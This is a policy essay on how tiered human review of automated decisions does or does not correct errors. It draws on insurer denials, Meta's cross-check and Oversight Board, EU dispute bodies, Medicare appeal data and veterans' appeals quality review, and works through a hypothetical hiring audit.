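In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on medical reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Company records showed that over two months in 2022 its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each case.

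The software checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files or applying medical knowledge to them. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna's estimates suggest why it didn't pay for real reviews. The company had previously just paid for one nerve test. It expected that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, careful review would have cost more than it saved.

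Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna described PxDx as simple code-matching software, not AI. It said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, ran only after treatment, and produced denials amounting to less than 1 percent of all claims. It added that most patients paid nothing extra when PxDx denied a claim. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's Payer Issues, covers a later rebuttal, which also responded to a lawsuit in California.

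These points matter for judging how much harm the denials did, but they don't show that the doctors added anything to the software's decisions. The July statement gives no alternative figure for the time spent per case.

Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden. On internal appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found the test medically necessary. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal a PxDx denial.

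In Poland, the main obstacle was the reviewers' lack of practical authority. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override a category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The way the software presented its results also made it hard to tell whether they fitted the jobseeker.

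More expertise would have helped little in either case. Cigna's doctors needed the file and time to read it. Even if a Polish adviser had both, a manager could still have forbidden the override.

### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and says the checklist isn't a test of legal compliance. Several items would help prevent what happened in Poland and at Cigna. The institution should state in the job description that reviewers may override the software. It should also cap cases per shift, keep reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and give them breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

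A daily cap on a specialist's cases protects the time for each case but lengthens the queue. If eight cases arrive a day and the company caps its only specialist at eight, the simple queueing model predicts a backlog that grows without limit. A company that sets a cap therefore also has to add specialist hours.

For decisions with legal or other serious effects on people, the EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person. It also recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements, with escalation to senior management where necessary. A company should be careful about escalating, because a senior manager may know less about floor coordinators than either reviewer and have more reason to protect the company. Another specialist should settle what Ruth's job involved, while senior management could decide whether to change the list of titles for everyone.

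The EDPS applies the same escalation process when a person disagrees with software that reports high confidence. This could discourage corrections, because disagreeing would involve the person's boss, while agreeing would end the case. The process would also apply to mistakes the software reports with high confidence, like Ruth's misread date. A company can avoid discouraging corrections by letting the specialist's decision stand and examining the disagreement afterwards.

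The checklist also says reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a wider fault. Ruth's manager has found such a fault in the list of titles and should be able to stop automatic rejections of floor coordinators that day, even during a hiring surge.

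## Assigning responsibility across the tiers

Stopping automatic rejections of floor coordinators protects future applicants, but somebody still has to correct the list of titles and find the coordinators the software has already rejected. The manager who decided Ruth's appeal runs a warehouse and has no budget for either task. Unless the company assigns each task to a named person, everyone can reasonably assume that someone else is doing it.

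### How tiers sharpen and blur responsibility

A specialist tier can make it clearer who is responsible for a decision. Software rejected Ruth by comparing her score with a cut-off that somebody had chosen months earlier, so no person had decided to reject her before she objected. After her appeal, a named manager explained in writing why her eight years count, and Ruth or a court can question that manager about the explanation.

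Tiers can also make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the recruiter leaves the disciplinary notes out of the file, and the manager, seeing no sign that Ruth handled discipline, confirms her rejection. The recruiter can then truthfully say that the manager decided, the manager that the file was incomplete, and the vendor that the employer chose the settings.

Relying on someone else's check may also make people less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot.

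In that experiment the other check came first, and there is less direct evidence about people who expect a later check. A recruiter who expects the manager to catch mistakes has less reason to look hard, but Shavell's work on appeals suggests that the threat of reversal can make a first decision-maker more careful. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether recruiters have to answer for their mistakes. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

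Overreliance on the second check is especially harmful in tiered review because most cases never reach it. In the earlier example, recruiters keep 750 of 1,000 contested cases. These include 80 wrong rejections, of which recruiters correct 60 percent. If they become less careful and correct only 50 percent, they miss 40 instead of 32, and no specialist sees the extra eight. The company should tell recruiters that the cases they keep are final unless the applicant appeals, and send them the specialist's reasons after every reversal.

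### Whether the recruiter is a "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the system protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

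Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The crew had enough information to recover, but the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft. The stall warning also stopped at extreme angles and came back whenever they began to correct the mistake.

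Ruth's recruiter could be in either position. A recruiter who sees only a score lacks information, like the operators at Three Mile Island. One who has the résumé, but only two minutes and a bonus for closing files, has little chance to use it. Elish's concept fits if the company blames a wrongful confirmation on either recruiter's carelessness, but it doesn't fit a recruiter who had the file, the time and the authority and never opened the résumé.

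The specialist is usually a poor fit. The manager from the other warehouse had the evidence, 45 minutes and the power to reverse the rejection, and would deserve most of the blame for misjudging it. However, a specialist can also be blamed for problems outside the case. If the company learned that its software had marked down hundreds of people for gaps caused by illness, it might point out that an employment lawyer reviewed contested rejections. The lawyer would have reviewed only a few of those cases and had no control over the software.

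Even a person who deserves some blame can receive too much of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a television programme. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

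Elish's argument is about whom the public blames, not who is legally liable, and she expects crumple zones mainly after well-publicised accidents. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the case and had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Hiring errors also come to light slowly, and public criticism tends to target companies. The lawsuit over Workday's software names the vendor, and the reporting on batch denials focused more on Cigna than on its individual doctors. Recruiters are therefore more likely to become crumple zones inside their own company than in public. If the log records who confirmed each rejection but not who maintains the list of titles, every failure will look like the recruiter's.

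European data protection law partly protects against this. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the deployer remains accountable and that its reviewers act as its agents. She argues that a deployer's formal assessment of privacy risks should therefore cover its reviewers' competence and performance as well as the software.

### Four responsibilities in the hiring case

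The company is answerable to Ruth no matter who signs the letter, but it still has to divide the work internally. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to allocate oversight tasks explicitly, and warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The company should therefore record who holds each responsibility and what power that person has to carry it out.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Power that person needs |
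|---|---|---|
| The single decision | Whoever signs it: the recruiter for the date, the manager from another warehouse for the title, the outside lawyer for the gap | To see the relevant evidence and change the outcome |
| The referral rule | The head of recruitment | To change the triggers and pay for more specialist hours |
| The software's faults | The manager in charge of HR software | To pause the software and demand repairs from the vendor |
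| Similar past cases | The HR director | To search old applications, reopen decisions and spend money |

This division changes who should answer for one mistake in Ruth's case. When she asked about her employment gap, the recruiter replied that gaps count against everybody. The recruiter had no legal training, and no rule required recruiters to refer questions about gaps. The head of recruitment should answer for the lack of a rule. The recruiter should answer for the mistake if such a rule had existed and the recruiter had ignored it.

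The software manager shouldn't be in charge of finding past victims, because a long list would make the manager look bad. The lawyer who would defend the company against the victims' claims shouldn't be in charge of it either. The HR director also has an interest in the company's reputation, but can at least authorise the interviews.

The contract should require the vendor to repair faults by a deadline and to warn its other customers about them. The software manager is still responsible too. If the vendor takes three months to fix how the software reads two-column résumés, the manager has to decide whether to keep using it in the meantime.

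### A referral rule that favoured the powerful

Referral rules need an owner partly because they can come to serve the organisation more than the people it judges. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, published an opinion on Meta's "cross-check" programme. Cross-check gave certain posts extra human review before Meta could remove them. Meta was taking about 100 million enforcement actions a day on Facebook and Instagram, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

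Users on special lists received this review automatically. The lists contained more than 660,000 entities in October 2021, including politicians, news organisations and business partners. According to the Board's full opinion, Meta also considered, for each user, how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake.

If software or a reviewer flagged a listed user's post, the post stayed online while a regional team with local knowledge examined it. If that team also found a violation, the case went to specialists who could apply exceptions to the rules. Ordinary users' posts could also qualify for a second review, but Meta guaranteed one only to listed users.

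The process ended as soon as any reviewer cleared the post, so extra tiers made mistaken removals less likely and mistaken clearances more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that two reviewers each make mistakes 10 percent of the time, independently. A harmless post would be removed only if both were wrong, which would happen 1 percent of the time, but a harmful post would stay up if either was wrong, which would happen 19 percent of the time. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important than limiting views of violating posts.

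Meta took more than five days on average to decide on listed users' posts, and people could still see the posts during that time. The Board also found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check, with its added tiers of review, was more accurate than the ordinary process.

The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta treat business partners separately from people whose speech matters for human rights. In its published response, Meta agreed to separate the two groups where possible and to clear its backlog. It refused to label listed accounts or let users apply for the lists, arguing that bad actors would take advantage.

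Meta also said in its response that when the general version of cross-check had a backlog, it let the previous reviewer's decision stand after a certain time. A reviewer who expected a second check could therefore have made the final decision without knowing it.

The distribution company would repeat Meta's mistake if it sent the hiring manager every rejected applicant whom a director or large customer had recommended. The software isn't wrong about these applicants more often, though they can cause more trouble when it is. The head of recruitment can guard against this by publishing the triggers and requiring a reason for each exception.

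### What a specialist's ruling should change

The manager's ruling on Ruth's title should change both the referral rule and the software. The software should pass every coordinator to a recruiter, who asks whether the applicant drew up the rota and handled discipline, and counts the years as management experience if they did both. The manager then needs to see only the unclear cases. This is better than just adding "floor coordinator" to the list of management titles, because some coordinators only hand out rotas that others drew up.

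If the lawyer rules that the company may not count a gap caused by illness, the repair can be broader. The software can't determine why someone was out of work, and asking every applicant would force some to disclose an illness. The simplest solution is to stop gaps from lowering anyone's score.

The software manager can then rerun old applications to find other people these faults affected. The manager should correct all the faults together, because testing one correction at a time could miss people like Ruth, whose score stayed below the cut-off after the recruiter fixed only the date. A recruiter should check each application whose result changes, because the corrected software may still be wrong.

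By then most of the jobs will be filled. The HR director can write to the people affected, explain the error and offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy. This works only if the company still has the applications, and privacy law may limit how long it can keep them, so the company should start with the rejected applications that are due to be deleted soonest.

Suppose instead that the company gives Ruth her interview and changes nothing else. The software keeps wrongly rejecting 40 coordinators a year, and a quarter of them object, the same share as in the earlier example. Even if the recruiter refers all ten objections and the manager corrects nine, 31 people remain wrongly rejected. At 2,000 of harm each, that is 62,000 a year. The company also pays 1,100 a year for recruiters and managers to review the ten objections, which all raise the same question.

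If the company applies a specialist's ruling widely, a mistake in that ruling affects everyone it covers. In the earlier example, a second specialist was too expensive for an ordinary rejection, but the expense is much easier to justify for a ruling that will decide 40 cases a year. The company should get the second opinion before it changes the rule, without making Ruth wait for it.

### When a case should leave the organisation

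Some disputes need a reviewer from outside the company. The misread date doesn't, because anyone can check it against the résumé. Ruth's coordinator title probably doesn't either, since a manager from another warehouse has little stake in the answer and would know more about the job than an outsider.

Ruth should, however, be able to take the dispute over the employment gap to a court or a public agency that handles discrimination complaints. If the company's chosen lawyer rules against her, the company has in effect cleared itself of breaking the law, and a ruling in her favour could have exposed it to other claims. An outside tier is also useful where a company is too small to have an uninvolved reviewer, or where someone could lose their home or medical care through a wrong decision before a court could hear the case.

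Outside review adds delay, and it works only if the reviewer can get the file and the organisation acts on the result. Existing schemes differ greatly on both of these conditions.

### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision before an independent dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years, after checking their expertise and their independence from platforms and users. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced another in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026).

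Users choose which body hears their case and usually pay little or nothing. This gives the bodies some reason to favour users, who might otherwise go elsewhere. The law limits that incentive by forbidding bodies to link their members' pay to the outcome.

Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but the bodies are weakened because their decisions aren't binding. Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking an average of 65 days each.

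In 72 percent of those decisions, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time, though that rate covers only decisions users chose to dispute. People with suspended accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre could review the evidence in fewer than 150 of them.

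The centre also decides only individual disputes and doesn't comment on general policy. Three civil-society groups tried to use it to expose wider failures by submitting many posts of alleged hate speech. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 and ruled against the platforms in 68 percent, but knew of only a handful of rulings that platforms had carried out. The decisions still had some use as evidence, because the centre passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks.

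### Independent medical review

American patients have a stronger right. If an insurer upholds its own refusal on medical grounds, most privately insured patients can take the case to an independent review organisation, whose decision binds the insurer. An outside doctor in such a review found Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test medically necessary after two Cigna doctors had refused to cover it.

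Who picks the reviewer depends on the plan. State regulators often assign the review organisation, but many employers that pay their workers' claims themselves contract with several organisations and rotate cases among them, so the reviewers depend on plans for business.

Case counts are split among state, federal and employer schemes, so they are hard to compare with the European figures. In California, about seven in ten patients who apply for review get the treatment, including those whose insurer agrees to cover it before a ruling.

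In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own refusal of care on appeal must send the case to an outside reviewer, whether or not the patient asks. This helps people who would have given up after the first appeal, but not those who never appealed.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board hears far fewer cases but can address the rules behind them. Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, who helped select the other members, and a trust that Meta finances now formally appoints them. People can appeal after exhausting Meta's own process, and the Board picks which cases to hear. Its rulings on cases bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024), but its policy recommendations aren't binding.

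In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board made Facebook take down deepfakes of a Muslim campaigner and a Scottish councillor. It also issued nine recommendations about the rules that had left them online (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board's charter commits Meta to considering whether it can apply a ruling to identical posts in similar contexts.

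The Oversight Board's 2026 case numbers had reached at least 47 in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Its influence on policy is harder to measure. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board's earlier *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put 74 percent of 317 recommendations in a favourable category, but that figure included work Meta said it was already doing.

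The Board has only recently begun to review bans on whole accounts. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's handling of them. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes another such case, which the Board announced on 2 December. Reviewing a few selected cases may improve the rules for everyone, but it offers little to the thousands of people who asked Appeals Centre Europe to restore an account.

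| | EU dispute bodies | Independent medical review | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | National regulators certify bodies; users choose one | Regulators assign reviewers, or plans rotate among contractors | A trust that Meta finances |
| Binding | No | Yes, on the insurer | Case rulings yes, recommendations no |
| Latest figures | Appeals Centre Europe: more than 10,200 decisions in a year, 72 percent by default | Scattered; in California about seven in ten applicants get the treatment | Case numbers up to at least 47 in 2026 |
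| Effect on similar cases | Indirect, through reports to regulators | Mostly limited to the patient | Recommendations, and possible action on identical posts |

An outside body for hiring disputes could combine the best of these features. A regulator would appoint the reviewers, and their rulings would bind the employer. If the employer failed to send the file within 30 days, the applicant would get an interview automatically, so withholding evidence would gain the employer nothing. The body could also require the employer to check for similar cases and report what it found. Without that power, the software could go on rejecting other coordinators even if Ruth won her case.

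## Measuring whether the tiers correct errors

An organisation can have qualified specialists, sensible referral rules and a named person for every task, and still leave most of its wrong decisions in place. To find out whether this is happening, it has to estimate how many of its decisions are wrong and how many of those its reviewers correct. The overturn rate doesn't provide either estimate, though it is much easier to calculate because it requires only counts of reviews and reversals.

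### What an overturn rate leaves out

Let q be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, r the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Then

overturn rate = q × r + (1 − q) × f

Very different values of q, r and f can produce the same rate. Here are three invented companies that each review 1,000 contested rejections and overturn 160:

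| | Rejections that were wrong | Wrong rejections corrected | Correct rejections reversed | Overturn rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 160 | 100% | 0% | 16% | 0 |
| Ordinary reviewers | 200 | 60% | 5% | 16% | 120 |
| Passive reviewers | 800 | 20% | 0% | 16% | 640 |

The ordinary reviewers (the generalists from the earlier cost comparison) make 160 reversals, and 40 of them are mistakes. A very low reversal rate is also ambiguous. If reviewers reverse 1 percent of decisions, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them.

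The cases that reach a reviewer are also unrepresentative. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why this happens in civil trials. When both sides can see who would win, they usually settle, so trials consist mostly of close cases. In their model, if the two sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs tend to win about half of trials, even if most of the original disputes had an obvious winner.

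Appeals against automated decisions are selected differently. Ruth can't settle with the software, and, as Shavell argued, people who know they were wronged have more reason to appeal, though many never do. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) add in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* that appeal rights are often one-sided, because people appeal when an agency refuses them benefits but not when it grants them by mistake. Likewise, no applicant will contest an interview they shouldn't have been offered, so appeals don't reveal the company's wrongful reversals.

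A reversal may also reflect new evidence, as the Supreme Court noted in *Mathews*. Ruth's corrected date exposed a mistake, but her coordinator years counted partly because of a rota she sent later. The company should record whether it reversed each decision because it misread the evidence it had, received new evidence, changed a rule, or gave in to avoid a dispute. A reversal based on new evidence can still reveal a fault in how the first decision was made. If the application form never asked who drew up the rota, the form needs fixing.

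### Medicare Advantage appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers often require approval before a patient receives a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million of that year's requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

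Appeals therefore overturned about 9.3 percent of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). Roughly 380,000 requests went through a refusal and an appeal before the insurer approved at least part of them. About 3.6 million refusals went unappealed, and these figures don't show how many of those were wrong. The 80.7 percent rate may not apply to them, because people may have appealed the strongest cases, and the 9.3 percent figure leaves out any errors among them. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked required documents, so the insurer could have been right to refuse them on the file it had.

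KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in 2025. That figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it may not be a fall from the earlier 80.7 percent. Federal rules let insurers publish the percentage without the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0 percent may have upheld every appealed refusal or received no appeals.

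Reversal rates vary widely between insurers. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5 percent of appealed refusals and Kaiser 51 percent. Only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's refusals led to an appeal. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its reviewers may rarely refuse its doctors' requests without good reason. Its lower reversal rate could also mean that its reviewers are harder to persuade.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of those refusals and won 95 percent of the appeals. The office concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients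 necessary care, and it was concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises a less damning possibility. When an insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to outside review, and losing there hurts the plan's official star rating. An insurer might reverse its refusal to avoid that, whatever the merits, which would resemble the settlements that Priest and Klein described.

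But the same threat applies to long-term hospital care, where insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed refusals. They may defend those refusals harder because the stays cost more. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay in 2023, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility stay. Or the nursing facility refusals may have been worse decisions. To find out, someone has to read the case files, including those of patients who never appealed.

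### A random sample of refusals

For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general's office examined 247 refusals of advance approval, chosen at random from those issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts checked them against Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the office counted the treatment as necessary.

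An estimated 13.3 percent of the refusals (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) were for requests that met Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit.

Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these wrong refusals within three months. The appeal tier corrected every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed, but most were never appealed.

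AHIP, the insurers' trade association, thought the findings gave a misleading impression. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), it stressed that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. That figure and the audit's 13 percent can both be right, because the 13 percent is a share of refusals, not of all requests. If insurers refuse 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse about 0.7 percent of requests. The audit estimated that these 15 insurers wrongly refused 1,631 requests in one week.

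The audit may have missed some wrongful refusals, because the panel rechecked a doctor's finding that a treatment was necessary, but a single doctor could find it unnecessary without a second opinion. It may also have counted a few permissible refusals as errors, because HHS OIG couldn't tell whether Medicare's guidance allowed some of the insurers' extra criteria.

Comparing the audit with that year's appeals also gives a rough idea of how many reversals corrected a mistake. In 2019 people appealed 7.5 percent of refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so at least 6 percent of all refusals were overturned on appeal. In the audit, only 2.8 percent of refusals were both wrong based on the existing file and reversed within three months. The two sources cover different insurers and periods, but the gap suggests that many reversals had another cause, such as a document that arrived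 late.

### A worked audit

The distribution company could audit its rejections. Suppose it rejects 1,000 applicants in a month, 100 of them appeal, and its reviewers overturn 80 of those rejections. (All figures for the company are invented.) The company knows from appeals alone that 80 rejections were wrong, or 8 percent of the total. It then picks 200 of the 900 unappealed rejections at random and has a specialist review each one afresh. The specialist finds that 20 were wrong, or 10 percent of the sample.

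If 10 percent of the 900 unappealed rejections were wrong, that adds 90 to the 80 found on appeal, for an estimated total of 170 wrong rejections, or 17 percent. The tiers corrected 80 of the 170, or 47 percent. The company needs this figure most, and it is far below the 80 percent overturn rate.

A different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of the 10 percent is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which falls to about 1.9 because the sample covers 200 of the 900. The 95 percent range is roughly 6.3 to 13.7 percent, or 57 to 123 wrong rejections. Adding the 80 from appeals gives a total of 137 to 203, or about 14 to 20 percent.

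That range assumes reviewers decided all 100 appeals correctly. If 15 of the 80 reversals were wrong, the estimate falls to 155. If 5 of the 20 rejections they upheld were wrong, it rises by 5. The company can check this by having another specialist review the appealed cases too.

The specialist doing the audit also makes mistakes. In the earlier cost comparison, specialists recognised 90 percent of wrong rejections and wrongly faulted 2 percent of correct ones. If a specialist with that accuracy judges 10 percent of rejections wrong, the implied true rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 9.1 percent, which means 82 wrong rejections instead of 90.

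At 100 per review, the sample of 200 costs 20,000. A sample of 50 would cost 5,000, but if it found 5 errors, the total number of errors could be from about 97 to 243. A small employer might accept that range for a first look, since even the low end exceeds the 80 errors it already knew about.

The company can learn more from the same budget by sampling suspicious files at a higher rate, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose 200 of the 900 files show an employment gap. The company reviews 100 of those and 100 of the other 700, and finds 30 errors among the gap files and 4 among the rest. The raw total, 34 of 200, overstates the error rate because gap files make up a larger share of the sample than of all the files. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimated 60 + 28 = 88 wrong rejections, about two-thirds of which involve a gap. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that staff who know which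 cases attract extra checks may take less care with the others.

One sampled file can also expose a fault that affects many people. When HHS OIG asked an insurer about a $108 physical therapy bill it had refused, the insurer discovered that its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the provider. The same fault may have affected 163 other bills.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

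Random sampling doesn't guarantee a useful audit. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly disability payments, and veterans who lose there can appeal to a federal court. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions at random for "quality review" by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

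In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reviews helped, using the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average in every other way. If the reviews had worked, the courts would have had fewer reasons to reject the reviewed decisions than the unreviewed ones.

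The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions failed on appeal. The estimates were precise, so the study wasn't too small to detect a benefit.

Ho and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two purposes. The lawyers were supposed to correct errors, but their reviews also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so every error they flagged made the Board look worse. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford institute where Ho is a fellow, explains that the Board counted errors very leniently and reported accuracy of 91 to 95 percent. Yet when veterans appealed decisions the lawyers had passed as error-free, nearly three-quarters came back to the agency for further work.

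Veterans chose which decisions to appeal, so that last figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of all "error-free" decisions were flawed. The random comparison doesn't have this weakness. The reviews' leniency also limits what they could achieve, because if the lawyers fault only 5 to 9 percent of drafts, they can improve at most that share.

David Ames, who once ran the review office, co-wrote the study. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with "the appearance of accuracy".

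The lenient counting began after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Board's calculations in 2002. GAO's *Board of Veterans' Appeals Has Made Improvements in Quality Assurance* (2005) describes how the Board responded, in part by no longer counting errors that couldn't lead a court to reverse a decision or send it back. This seemingly reasonable change gave reviewers a reason to dismiss a mistake as harmless.

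The accuracy rate also stayed suspiciously high as the Board decided more cases. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* points out that the Board still reported 94 percent accuracy in 2018, when it decided 62 percent more cases than in 2017.

Several problems remained years later. Curda (2023), in *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process*, testified for the GAO that reviewers looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore the memos, and the Board didn't monitor whether they corrected the errors. The GAO couldn't verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined. The sample of about 300 drafts a month gave the Board a precise measure of the wrong thing, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points over a year.

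The experiment tested one programme, in which lawyers reviewed drafts by human judges, and it would have missed improvements that had no effect on appeals or their results, so it doesn't prove that specialists can't correct errors. It does show that expertise and random selection aren't enough. The distribution company should keep its audit away from anyone whose bonus depends on the result. It should also ask the auditor whether each rejection was right, because asking only whether it was defensible would repeat the Board's mistake.

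### Planted cases and blind re-review

The company can use planted cases to test the whole system, as well as to choose reviewers, by putting them into the recruiters' queue under new names. Suppose it plants 40 wrong rejections. The recruiters correct 18, wrongly confirm 10 and refer 12 to the specialists, who correct 11 of them.

The specialists' success rate is 92 percent, but the system as a whole corrected only 29 of 40 errors, or about 73 percent. Ten of the 11 failures happened before a specialist saw the file, so a better lawyer would hardly help. The company should also plant some correct rejections to measure wrongful reversals. The method works best for errors that are visible in the file, because the applicants are invented and a reviewer can't check facts by phoning a former supervisor.

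In a blind re-review, a second specialist decides a case without seeing the software's output or the first specialist's conclusion. This tests consistency on real cases, including those with no agreed answer. The company should compare the specialists' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. If two specialists each confirm 80 percent of rejections at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. Agreement of 85 percent is then only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

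When two specialists disagree about a case, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a third specialist can help establish which. Specialists who agree may still share a mistake, so a few of the reviewers should come from outside the company.

### Referring some cases at random

Neither method shows whether recruiters are keeping cases they should refer. To test that, the company can send specialists a random sample of the cases recruiters would normally keep. Each recruiter first records a decision, and the specialist then decides the case without seeing the recruiter's decision.

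Say the company does this with 100 cases, and the specialist disagrees with the recruiter on nine. A second specialist, who doesn't know who reached which answer, sides with the first specialist on seven and the recruiter on two. The extra tier prevented seven errors and introduced two, for a net gain of five. At 2,000 of harm per error, that gain is worth 10,000, which is what 100 specialist reviews cost.

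On these figures, referring all the cases recruiters now keep would just break even. But 100 cases are too few to be sure, since the true net gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11. The seven corrected cases may be more informative than the total. If five of them involve an unfamiliar job title, the company should refer cases with unfamiliar titles and leave the rest with the recruiters.

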